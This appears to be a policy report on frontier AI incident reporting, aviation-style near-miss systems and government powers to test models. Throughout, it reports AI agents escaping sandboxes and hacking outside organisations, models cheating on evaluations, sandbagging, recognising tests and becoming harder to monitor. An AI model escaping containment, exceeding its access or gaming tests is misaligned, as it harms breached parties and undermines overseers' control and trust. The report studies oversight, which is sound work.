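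Companies have also been slow to report incidents after discovering them. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout up to the end of November 2026 had clearly met the threshold in the state laws. Anthropic was right to be candid about the visa forms, but other companies facing the same gap in the law were less open.

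### Washington demands disclosure

The visa forms prompted the federal government to act. At the start of October, President Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. That month the task force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

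*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. It is unclear what law the task force could use to enforce the demand. No federal statute clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Trump called the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September "morally binding". A company that ignored the demand would risk angering an administration with many other ways to hurt it, which may be enough to make companies comply for now. But "incidents" has no legal definition here, so companies can't look up what the demand covers, and a later administration could drop the demand immediately.

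The task force assigned the details to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. He is to design a process for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period for the task force to work out how the government should handle advanced AI, according to a second article by Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

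A day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Their main contribution is a definition of a "super intelligence control incident" that doesn't depend on harm. As Hoefer summarises it, such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby undermines the rules or safeguards that its operator uses to confine it to its task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker mainly caused the behaviour, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page the agent reads.

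Both 2026 cases fit this wording much better than they fit the statutes. The OpenAI agents broke through a sandbox, and the Anthropic model left the practice environment. Neither company would have had to decide whether its model was being deceptive or how much the incident had increased the risk of catastrophe. Companies and regulators could still disagree about what counts as "significant".

The practices also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They set up channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. They say companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Following these practices would be far more useful than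 the short and plain statement that California requires, but no company has to follow them.

California could change that without a new statute. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting rules if the federal standards are at least as strict. If the office designated a federal document and a developer chose to follow it, any failure to meet its standards would violate California law. But few developers are likely to volunteer for a broader duty than they already have.

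### The case for reporting more

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, infers from how recent incidents came to light that reporting requirements have important gaps, both in finding incidents and in learning from them. Several jurisdictions already had requirements at the time, but the public heard about the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and AI developers that chose to disclose them.

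The inference is reasonable but not certain, because incident reports to California are confidential and the state may have received some without the public knowing. That doubt doesn't apply to the Hugging Face breach, because officials said their threshold did not cover it.

Kara wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, and to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Both 2026 cases happened during testing. The state laws already apply to internal use, and their forms ask about it, but the harm requirement means this coverage rarely matters in practice. Controls or staff will usually stop a model that misbehaves inside the company before it injures anyone. If companies only have to report injuries, officials will learn about controls that failed completely but not about near misses.

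The brief also recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve. An investigator who arrives weeks after an agent escapes needs logs of what it did. If the company deleted them or never kept them, there may be no way to tell deception from a clumsy attempt to finish a task. Kara also calls for more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward. A duty to report can't start until the developer knows that its model was responsible.

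Kara would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigate. The brief says that limited, voluntary investigations like this have produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but that their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules don't require independent investigations or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Under Kara's proposals, the developer would have to plan how to fix the failure, someone would check that it had carried out the plan, and other developers would be told the lessons.

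Independent investigation is probably the most valuable item on the list, and the most expensive. A company investigating itself has an incentive to conclude that the cause was a one-off mistake in a test setup, while an outsider might find that the same monitoring gap exists across the company. The proposal needs a rule for which events are "sufficiently serious", and enough investigators who understand frontier models and don't depend on the developers for work.

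### Would officials drown in reports?

One objection to broader rules is that they would produce more reports than anyone could read. Models often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". If every attempt counted as a near miss, a state office could receive thousands of notices about models that took shortcuts in coding tests and overlook one about a real escape. Engineers would also have to write reports during an emergency, when they should be regaining control of the model.

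Governments should ask for less detail about more events. Arnold and Llerena suggest that existing reports are short enough to cover a wide range of incidents, while the law reserves demanding disclosures for a narrow set. If reporting quickly would interfere with the response, a company could first send a simple notice, then give a full account once it has dealt with the problem or when officials ask. Companies could include less urgent events in periodic reports, aggregating and anonymising some of them. For example, a quarterly count of cheating attempts would show whether the problem was growing, without requiring a separate form for each attempt.

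*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries and discusses mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels, among other design choices. A reporting system can use both. For example, it could require developers to report an agent that reached a computer outside its test environment, and let them report stranger or more ambiguous events voluntarily.

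Broader reporting could also discourage companies from testing rigorously, because a developer that runs hard tests will find and have to report more incidents than one that runs easy tests. Arnold and Llerena see this risk wherever the law requires companies to report the results of assessments but sets no minimum standard for them. They would set minimum requirements so that a company couldn't report fewer incidents simply by testing less.

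The complaint about vague thresholds is harder to answer. A company that can't tell whether an event counts may report everything to be safe, or may get legal advice that it needn't report anything. Existing law already has this fault in the terms "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk". But the alternatives aren't obviously clearer. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether information is likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, for example because it points to advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, reveals a failure of safety or security, or is unexpected, but researchers at a frontier company see something unexpected most weeks.

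Reporting thresholds work best when they depend on facts that a company can establish within a day or two. A company can usually tell from its logs whether an agent left its sandbox, used a password nobody gave it or contacted an outside system, but it may take months to determine whether the agent was being deceptive. Lawmakers could require companies to report actions like these in every case and leave the question of deception to the investigation.

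Any list of reportable incidents will soon be incomplete, so Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have a narrow power to revise it. Officials could then add new kinds of incident as models change and drop kinds that have become well understood. New York's office is better placed to do this than California's because it has the power to consider new reporting requirements.

The remaining obstacle is that an honest report can hurt the company that writes it. A good report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. The problem is worse for near misses, because the company can often say nothing and expect nobody to find out. Kara therefore recommends trying out safe harbours, which promise reduced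 penalties or none to those who report early and candidly.

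## How does aviation get near misses reported, and would it work for AI?

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report near misses and their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and they can usually avoid a penalty for a mistake they report. Accidents must be reported separately to a board that investigates them but can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and does punish people, runs neither reporting system.

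### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators found another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots.

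The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975 and handed it to NASA within a year. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and grants the immunity, while NASA receives the reports.

Suppose a pilot mistakes a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway, stops just in time, and submits a report form online or by post. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read the report within five working days. They may phone the pilot for clarification, and they combine reports about the same event. They remove anything that could identify the pilot, including the company's name (NASA, 2021). NASA returns the strip of the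 form with the pilot's name on it as proof of filing. It enters a coded version of the report in a public database and destroys the original.

If a report reveals a hazard, the analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 they alerted Los Angeles airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge the "X" painted on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. The ASRS has no authority to order corrections.

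In return for the report, the FAA will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

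The FAA can still use evidence from other sources to find that the person broke the rules. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot for a mistake the airline discovers itself.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and NASA issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

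### The board that cannot punish

The ASRS handles incidents and their precursors, while accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) (NASA, 2016). Federal regulations require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. A crew knows at once whether one of these has happened, so nobody has to judge whether the event "materially increased" a risk.

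The NTSB is independent of the FAA. It can issue subpoenas, take possession of wreckage and read the flight recorders. Airlines and manufacturers lend it technical staff, but it keeps out lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. It publishes a probable cause and recommends changes, which the FAA must respond to within 90 days but doesn't have to adopt. The NTSB can't fine anyone, and federal law bars plaintiffs from using its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. The FAA can still punish an airline over the same accident, but it has to build its own case.

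### Does reporting make flying safer?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has probably made flying safer, but nobody can say by how much. NASA, which runs it, calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". NASA can point to particular changes that drew on ASRS reports, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and activity during critical phases of flight. US airlines have become far safer since the 1970s, but they also got better engines, better simulators and automatic warnings of terrain and other aircraft over the same period. The ASRS covered the whole country from the start, so there is no comparison group.

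The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it can rise when there are more hazards or when people become more willing to report them. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called a surge in reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a separate programme for air traffic controllers that produced far more voluntary reports than controllers had filed before. The most likely reason is that controllers became more willing to report, since nothing suggests that they suddenly made more mistakes.

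Someone also has to read the reports and act on them. An older InvestigateWest article found that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them, and that funding had been flat since 1997. Regulators also sometimes miss patterns in data that already exist. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. That March, the NTSB reported that helicopters and commercial planes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there 15,214 times in just over three years.

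### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Three official inquiries examined how the FAA had approved the design: an international panel of regulators (the Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), the Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) and the House Transportation Committee (2020).

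Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA authorises certain staff at manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf while they stay on the manufacturer's payroll. The inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

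Boeing first presented MCAS as a modest system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and gave it much more power over the tail. The inspector general found that Boeing didn't submit certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

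The ASRS could not have revealed any of this before the first crash. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so pilots, who file most of the reports, didn't know the system existed. After the crash, some American pilots filed complaints about the aircraft, and one captain called the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". By then the FAA had better evidence of its own. According to the House committee, an internal analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

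A reporting system for honest mistakes doesn't replace a regulator that examines the design itself. AI regulation is currently more like the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since developers run most of the tests on their own models and write up the results.

### Who would report AI near misses?

An AI version of the ASRS would take reports from individuals, such as an engineer who sees an agent searching for passwords or an outside tester who sees one leave its test environment. They could file without a manager's permission, which matters most when managers have rejected a staff member's concern.

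NASA's system wouldn't appeal much to AI researchers. Pilots report because the FAA can suspend their certificates, and reporting can get that penalty waived. AI researchers need no licence, and the existing reporting laws penalise companies, so a waiver would give researchers nothing. They mainly fear their employers, so they would need secrecy, protection from retaliation and a guarantee that a confidentiality agreement can't stop them from filing.

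The federal near-miss channel is for organisations. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which set it up, asks companies to choose their own criteria and severity scores. It leaves further work on the scores for later, so two companies may rate the same event very differently.

Some of the people worth hearing from don't work for a frontier developer. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between devices) that adapted its strategy as it spread. A developer can't log what its model does on someone else's computer, so reports of such incidents would have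 to come from victims and security researchers.

#### Can anyone stay anonymous?

The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots and many airlines, but only a handful of frontier developers. A report that an agent broke out of a hacking test and attacked a well-known platform for sharing models would identify the company even with its name removed. Perhaps six people at the company would have seen the event, and their manager could guess which of them wrote the report. The recipient could hide more by delaying publication, combining reports or cutting technical detail, but each would make the reports less useful to other developers.

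Governments also have more reason to know which company a report concerns in AI than in aviation. A badly painted taxiway can confuse any airline's pilots, so the airport can fix it without knowing who complained. A fault in an AI system may be specific to one model, and officials can't follow it up without knowing which company's model it is. The best compromise is probably to conceal who filed the report and tell only a few officials which company it concerns. NASA's practice of destroying the original report would also have to change, because investigators may need the logs.

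#### Who could play NASA's part?

CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, seems the obvious candidate because it has technical staff and already receives near-miss reports through the federal channel. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, so anyone considering a candid report might reasonably assume that it would reach the White House.

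The developers could set up a body to receive reports themselves. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents among its members. Each member could lose money through the others' carelessness, so members would have a reason to question each other's accounts of incidents. But they would also share an interest in keeping bad news from regulators. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing information for collective learning from formally notifying a government body. An insurer could be very good at sharing information among its members and still leave the government uninformed.

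NASA is a plausible choice to run a reporting system for AI. It already runs a confidential one for railways with the Federal Railroad Administration, so it knows how to protect people who report problems outside aviation. It would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who understand frontier models.

### Would an AI investigation board have enough to do?

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and pointed to the FAA and the NTSB as models, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). The NTSB investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, most involving small private aircraft, which keeps its investigators practised for rare disasters.

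An AI board's workload would depend almost entirely on which events it could investigate. If it could investigate only a "critical safety incident" under state law, it might have had no cases in 2026, since Fischer and Presta found no breakout that clearly met that definition. Under NIST's broader definition of a control incident, it would have had several substantial cases from the year's publicly known breakouts alone, including those at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and near misses would add more. That is enough work for a small permanent staff, but too few cases for statistics like aviation's. Developers could still learn a good deal from each case, because they build similar agents and test them in similar ways.

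The US has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Biden administration launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and it completed three reviews, including one that found Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email. The board had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone networks. An AI board would need to be established by statute, with full-time investigators and the power to compel evidence.

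### Would a safe harbour excuse negligence?

On 12 November 2026 the White House's AI task force discussed easing penalties so that more incidents would be reported. Accounts differ on who would benefit. According to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, an unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for at least 12 months to encourage AI companies to report major incidents. Task force officials had argued that agencies' criteria for acting on cybersecurity incidents may be outdated and deter companies from sharing important information.

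The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story based on an official statement, describes a narrower suggestion, in which critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and weaknesses in their systems without fear of legal consequences. Both accounts describe suggestions, not rules.

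If the first account is right, the administration changed course quickly. In October the task force warned developers that it would not tolerate late notice, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration's embrace of legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

The case for a safe harbour is strongest for near misses. If a company can keep an event secret, the government loses very little by waiving the penalty, because it would never have had the evidence to impose it. A safe harbour could also speed up reports of incidents that do harm outsiders. OpenAI was late to tell Australia about the Medicare breach because it was waiting to finish an internal investigation, and it later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If the safe harbour covered early, incomplete reports, companies would have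 less reason to wait until their investigations were finished.

The objection is that the promise may also cover negligence. Suppose one company skips a security review to save two weeks, and another does the review but misses a flaw. An agent escapes from each, and both companies report it the next morning. A cap on liability that depends only on reporting would treat both companies the same. It could even encourage companies to skip reviews, since they would know in advance that reporting an escape quickly would limit their liability.

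Aviation's waiver is much narrower than the reported proposal. It covers only inadvertent violations, excludes accidents, and isn't available to anyone with a recent violation. A cap for companies that report "major" incidents would cover the kind of event that aviation's waiver excludes. The ASRS is therefore good evidence for a safe harbour for near misses, but little evidence for one that covers serious harm.

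It is also unclear how much protection the government can offer companies that report. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such break-ins. Federal agencies can waive their own penalties, but they can't stop a state's investigation or a victim's lawsuit without help from Congress, so a company that mainly fears being sued would still have reason not to report.

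A safe harbour would work better alongside a duty to report, with a heavy penalty for a company that hides an incident and little or no penalty for one that reports it within days. The safe harbour should exclude recklessness and repeated failures of the same safeguard, and leave the company liable to anyone it harmed. Congress could also bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence while letting them prove the same facts by other means, much as it has done for the NTSB's conclusions. The company would still choose what to put in the report, so an official who suspected an omission would need the power to ask for the logs.

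## What can governments demand to see and test?

The European Commission can require a frontier developer to hand over documents and open its models to testing, and can fine a company that refuses. The US and British governments also test frontier models, but only when developers agree. The difference matters most when managers want to hide a danger, because a company that leaves something out of its reports is unlikely to volunteer it to a tester.

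### The EU can insist

Three articles of the AI Act give the European Commission its powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents the act makes it keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the company is complying. A request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The main advantage over a scheduled report is that officials choose the questions. For example, if a company reports that its model stayed below a danger threshold, officials can ask for the raw results.

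The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office test models itself if the answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risk is the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. An alert from the act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can trigger a systemic risk investigation. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

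The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), issued in July, allows the Commission to demand source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Testers can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so a company can't provide a connection too slow to be useful. And it can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did, since the company could otherwise study the government's questions and train its next model to pass them.

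*Article 93* covers what the European Commission can request afterwards, up to withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so if the AI Office can't test models well, it will struggle to use this power too.

#### What the Commission has asked so far

The only known uses of these powers are requests for information. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the first requests date from 24 August, and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the first requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients.

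The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin relays. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

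Article 91 is for questions like that last one. No incident report would have answered it, because a model can be hard to monitor before it has done anything wrong.

#### Where the powers stop

The dispute over the act's scope is about its exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say this exemption prevents the Commission from examining the tests that went wrong. If they are right, the Commission could get employee-level access to a model on sale in Europe but would have no right to see the stronger model those employees use at work.

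The three articles also don't mention entering a developer's offices or questioning its staff. In competition cases the Commission can do both, and can arrive unannounced. Under the AI Act it has to send a reasoned request with a deadline, which gives a company time to prepare. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the labs.

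Governments also need staff to run the tests. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. Those 40 would have to examine several companies' models, and hundreds of specialists may have worked on each one.

### The US has agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no power to demand a model and relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The technology site Doolpa's *CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment AI Testing Deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026) adds that the companies were expected to supply versions of their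 models with the safeguards disabled. If so, American officials may get better access through these agreements than European officials have yet obtained by law.

Voluntary access has advantages. A company that wants the government's help, for example in finding out whether its model could reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons, will send engineers to explain how the model works, rather than the lawyers it might send under legal compulsion. But when access is voluntary, the company can also end the arrangement, delay delivering a model until the week of its launch, or leave out the model it is most worried about.

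The White House has tried to make testing more routine without making it compulsory. An executive order asks developers to give the government previews of powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating these models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with selected companies.

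The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the campaign group Protect Democracy, which had sued for the policy under freedom of information law, obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) stressed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the revelation was "very" partial.

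There is good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knows them can train its model to answer them, and a published list of dangerous tasks would help people who want to carry them out. Neither risk is a reason to hide which models the government tests, how long before release it gets them, or what happens if one does badly. Without knowing those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a company has skipped a test. They can't judge the quality of the tests either, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

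American officials can compel evidence once they are investigating a possible violation, but this comes after the harm. California's attorney general, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Mills reports that in September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

### The UK depends on goodwill

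The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a strong technical reputation but no legal powers. Governments and developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that the institute would test models before release. By May 2024 a House of Commons committee was worried that some developers had not allowed this, according to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*. Publicity was the only sanction available, and Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

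Access then improved. According to Westminster Brief's record of a parliamentary debate in May 2026, a minister said the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic over its Mythos model. Later that year, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. Martino Lena notes that within days the company's chief executive had promised to bring in outside evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic may have had sensible reasons for both decisions, but the British government couldn't overrule either.

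This shows the main weakness of relying on cooperation. A company can give access to its models for years and then withhold the one that matters. AISI also can't ask for a model it hasn't heard of, such as one a developer uses only internally, and it can't require a company to delay a release until AISI's testers finish.

In evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, the government defended building expertise in the public sector first, partly through AISI, and then moving quickly to regulate where things go wrong. This order is reasonable, because a regulator gains little from the right to demand a model it can't understand. But AISI has now tested frontier models for about three years, so lack of expertise is a weaker reason for withholding powers than it was in 2023. MPs returned to the subject in November 2026 with the Commons committee report *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and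 security*.

### How much access is enough?

A government that can demand access still has to decide what to ask for. Each deeper level of access can reveal dangers that the previous one can't.

Anyone can test **the public product** to see whether its safeguards work against people who try to get round them. Such tests reveal much less about what the model could do if the safeguards failed. When a model refuses to help design a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have helped. OpenAI faced this problem in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena explains that it counted refusals as successes, which means it assumed the model could have done whatever it declined to do.

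**The model without safeguards.** A "helpful-only" version, like the ones developers' staff use, removes most of that ambiguity. Testing it shows what a criminal could do after stealing the model or breaking its safeguards. This version is probably the most useful thing for a government to obtain, because laws on catastrophic risk mostly concern such abilities. It reveals less about what a model would do on its own initiative.

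**Reasoning traces and logs.** A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works through a problem, before answering. It may include text saying that the task looks like a test, or describing a way to cheat. Logs record what an agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. Traces are weaker evidence than logs, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable.

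**Internal documents** are the best way to find a concern that managers have rejected, short of talking to the person who raised it. Emails, draft risk assessments and minutes of launch meetings can show that a safety team objected and how managers replied. They can also show which tests the company considered and dropped. But officials have to know what to request. The FAA couldn't have asked Boeing for the results of the MCAS simulator session, because it had never heard of the session. A request for every test of a particular danger, including abandoned ones, is harder to evade than a request for a named report. If the request is too broad, though, the company may send officials more pages than they can read.

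Examiners with access to a model's weights and internals can study its internal calculations as well as the text it produces. They can look for signals that the model has recognised a test, suppress those signals and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also retrain the model briefly to find out whether it has been hiding an ability. These methods offer the best chance of catching a model that deliberately performs badly in tests, which people at the company may not have noticed. The methods are still immature, and examiners who find no sign of this behaviour can't be sure that it is absent.

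The costs rise along with the benefits.

| Access | Cost in security | Cost in trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | None beyond ordinary use | None |
| Model without safeguards | A stolen login gives a criminal a model that refuses nothing | Abilities of a product the company may not have announced |
| Reasoning traces and logs | May contain users' private data or software flaws that nobody has fixed | Rivals could use traces to train their own models |
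| Internal documents | Describe weak points in safeguards and security | Research plans, training methods and launch dates |
| Internals, on the company's machines | Examiners could be bribed or hacked, but the weights stay put | Design of the model |
| A copy of the weights | A thief can run the model indefinitely, with its safeguards removed | Almost everything the company has spent on training |

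Officials need the deepest access only for some evaluations, and the European regulation says that access must suit the evaluation's aims. Testing whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon takes biologists and a version of the model without safeguards. Investigating whether a model has been deceiving its developer may require every other kind of access as well.

### Why not give the state a copy of the weights?

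A government with its own copy of a model could test it whenever it liked, without the developer watching. But most testing schemes leave the weights with the developer, for three strong reasons.

The main risk of giving governments copies of model weights is theft. Every extra copy gives foreign spies and criminals another place to attack, and a stolen copy can't be recalled. Governments are not obviously better at guarding secrets than technology companies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. An agency holding the weights of every leading model would be an even more attractive target, since one successful attack would yield them all.

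Running the model is also expensive. A frontier model needs a large cluster of specialised chips and software written for it, so an agency with a copy would have to either build a small version of the developer's data centre or ask the developer to run the model anyway.

The third reason is that a government might use the model for other purposes. A copy obtained for safety testing could help an intelligence agency break into computers or a police force search through private messages. Developers and citizens would both have reason to oppose giving a government weights it could use this way.

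When tests run on the developer's premises, the company controls the machines, so it could watch the tests or supply a model slightly different from the one it uses. The EU's power to have logging switched off would in principle stop the company from watching, but officials would need to check that logging was really off. To detect a substituted model, examiners can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights they test and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use, since the two match only if the files are identical. Examiners would have to take the second fingerprint themselves, from the servers that do the company's daily work.

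Some tests can't take place on a company's ordinary machines. Officials who want to know whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon have to compare its answers with classified information, which they can't show to the company's engineers. The developer can instead install the model temporarily in a secure government facility, and both sides can later confirm that it was deleted. This still creates a second copy of the model, but for weeks instead of years, and only for risks that can't be tested another way.

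#### Protecting trade secrets

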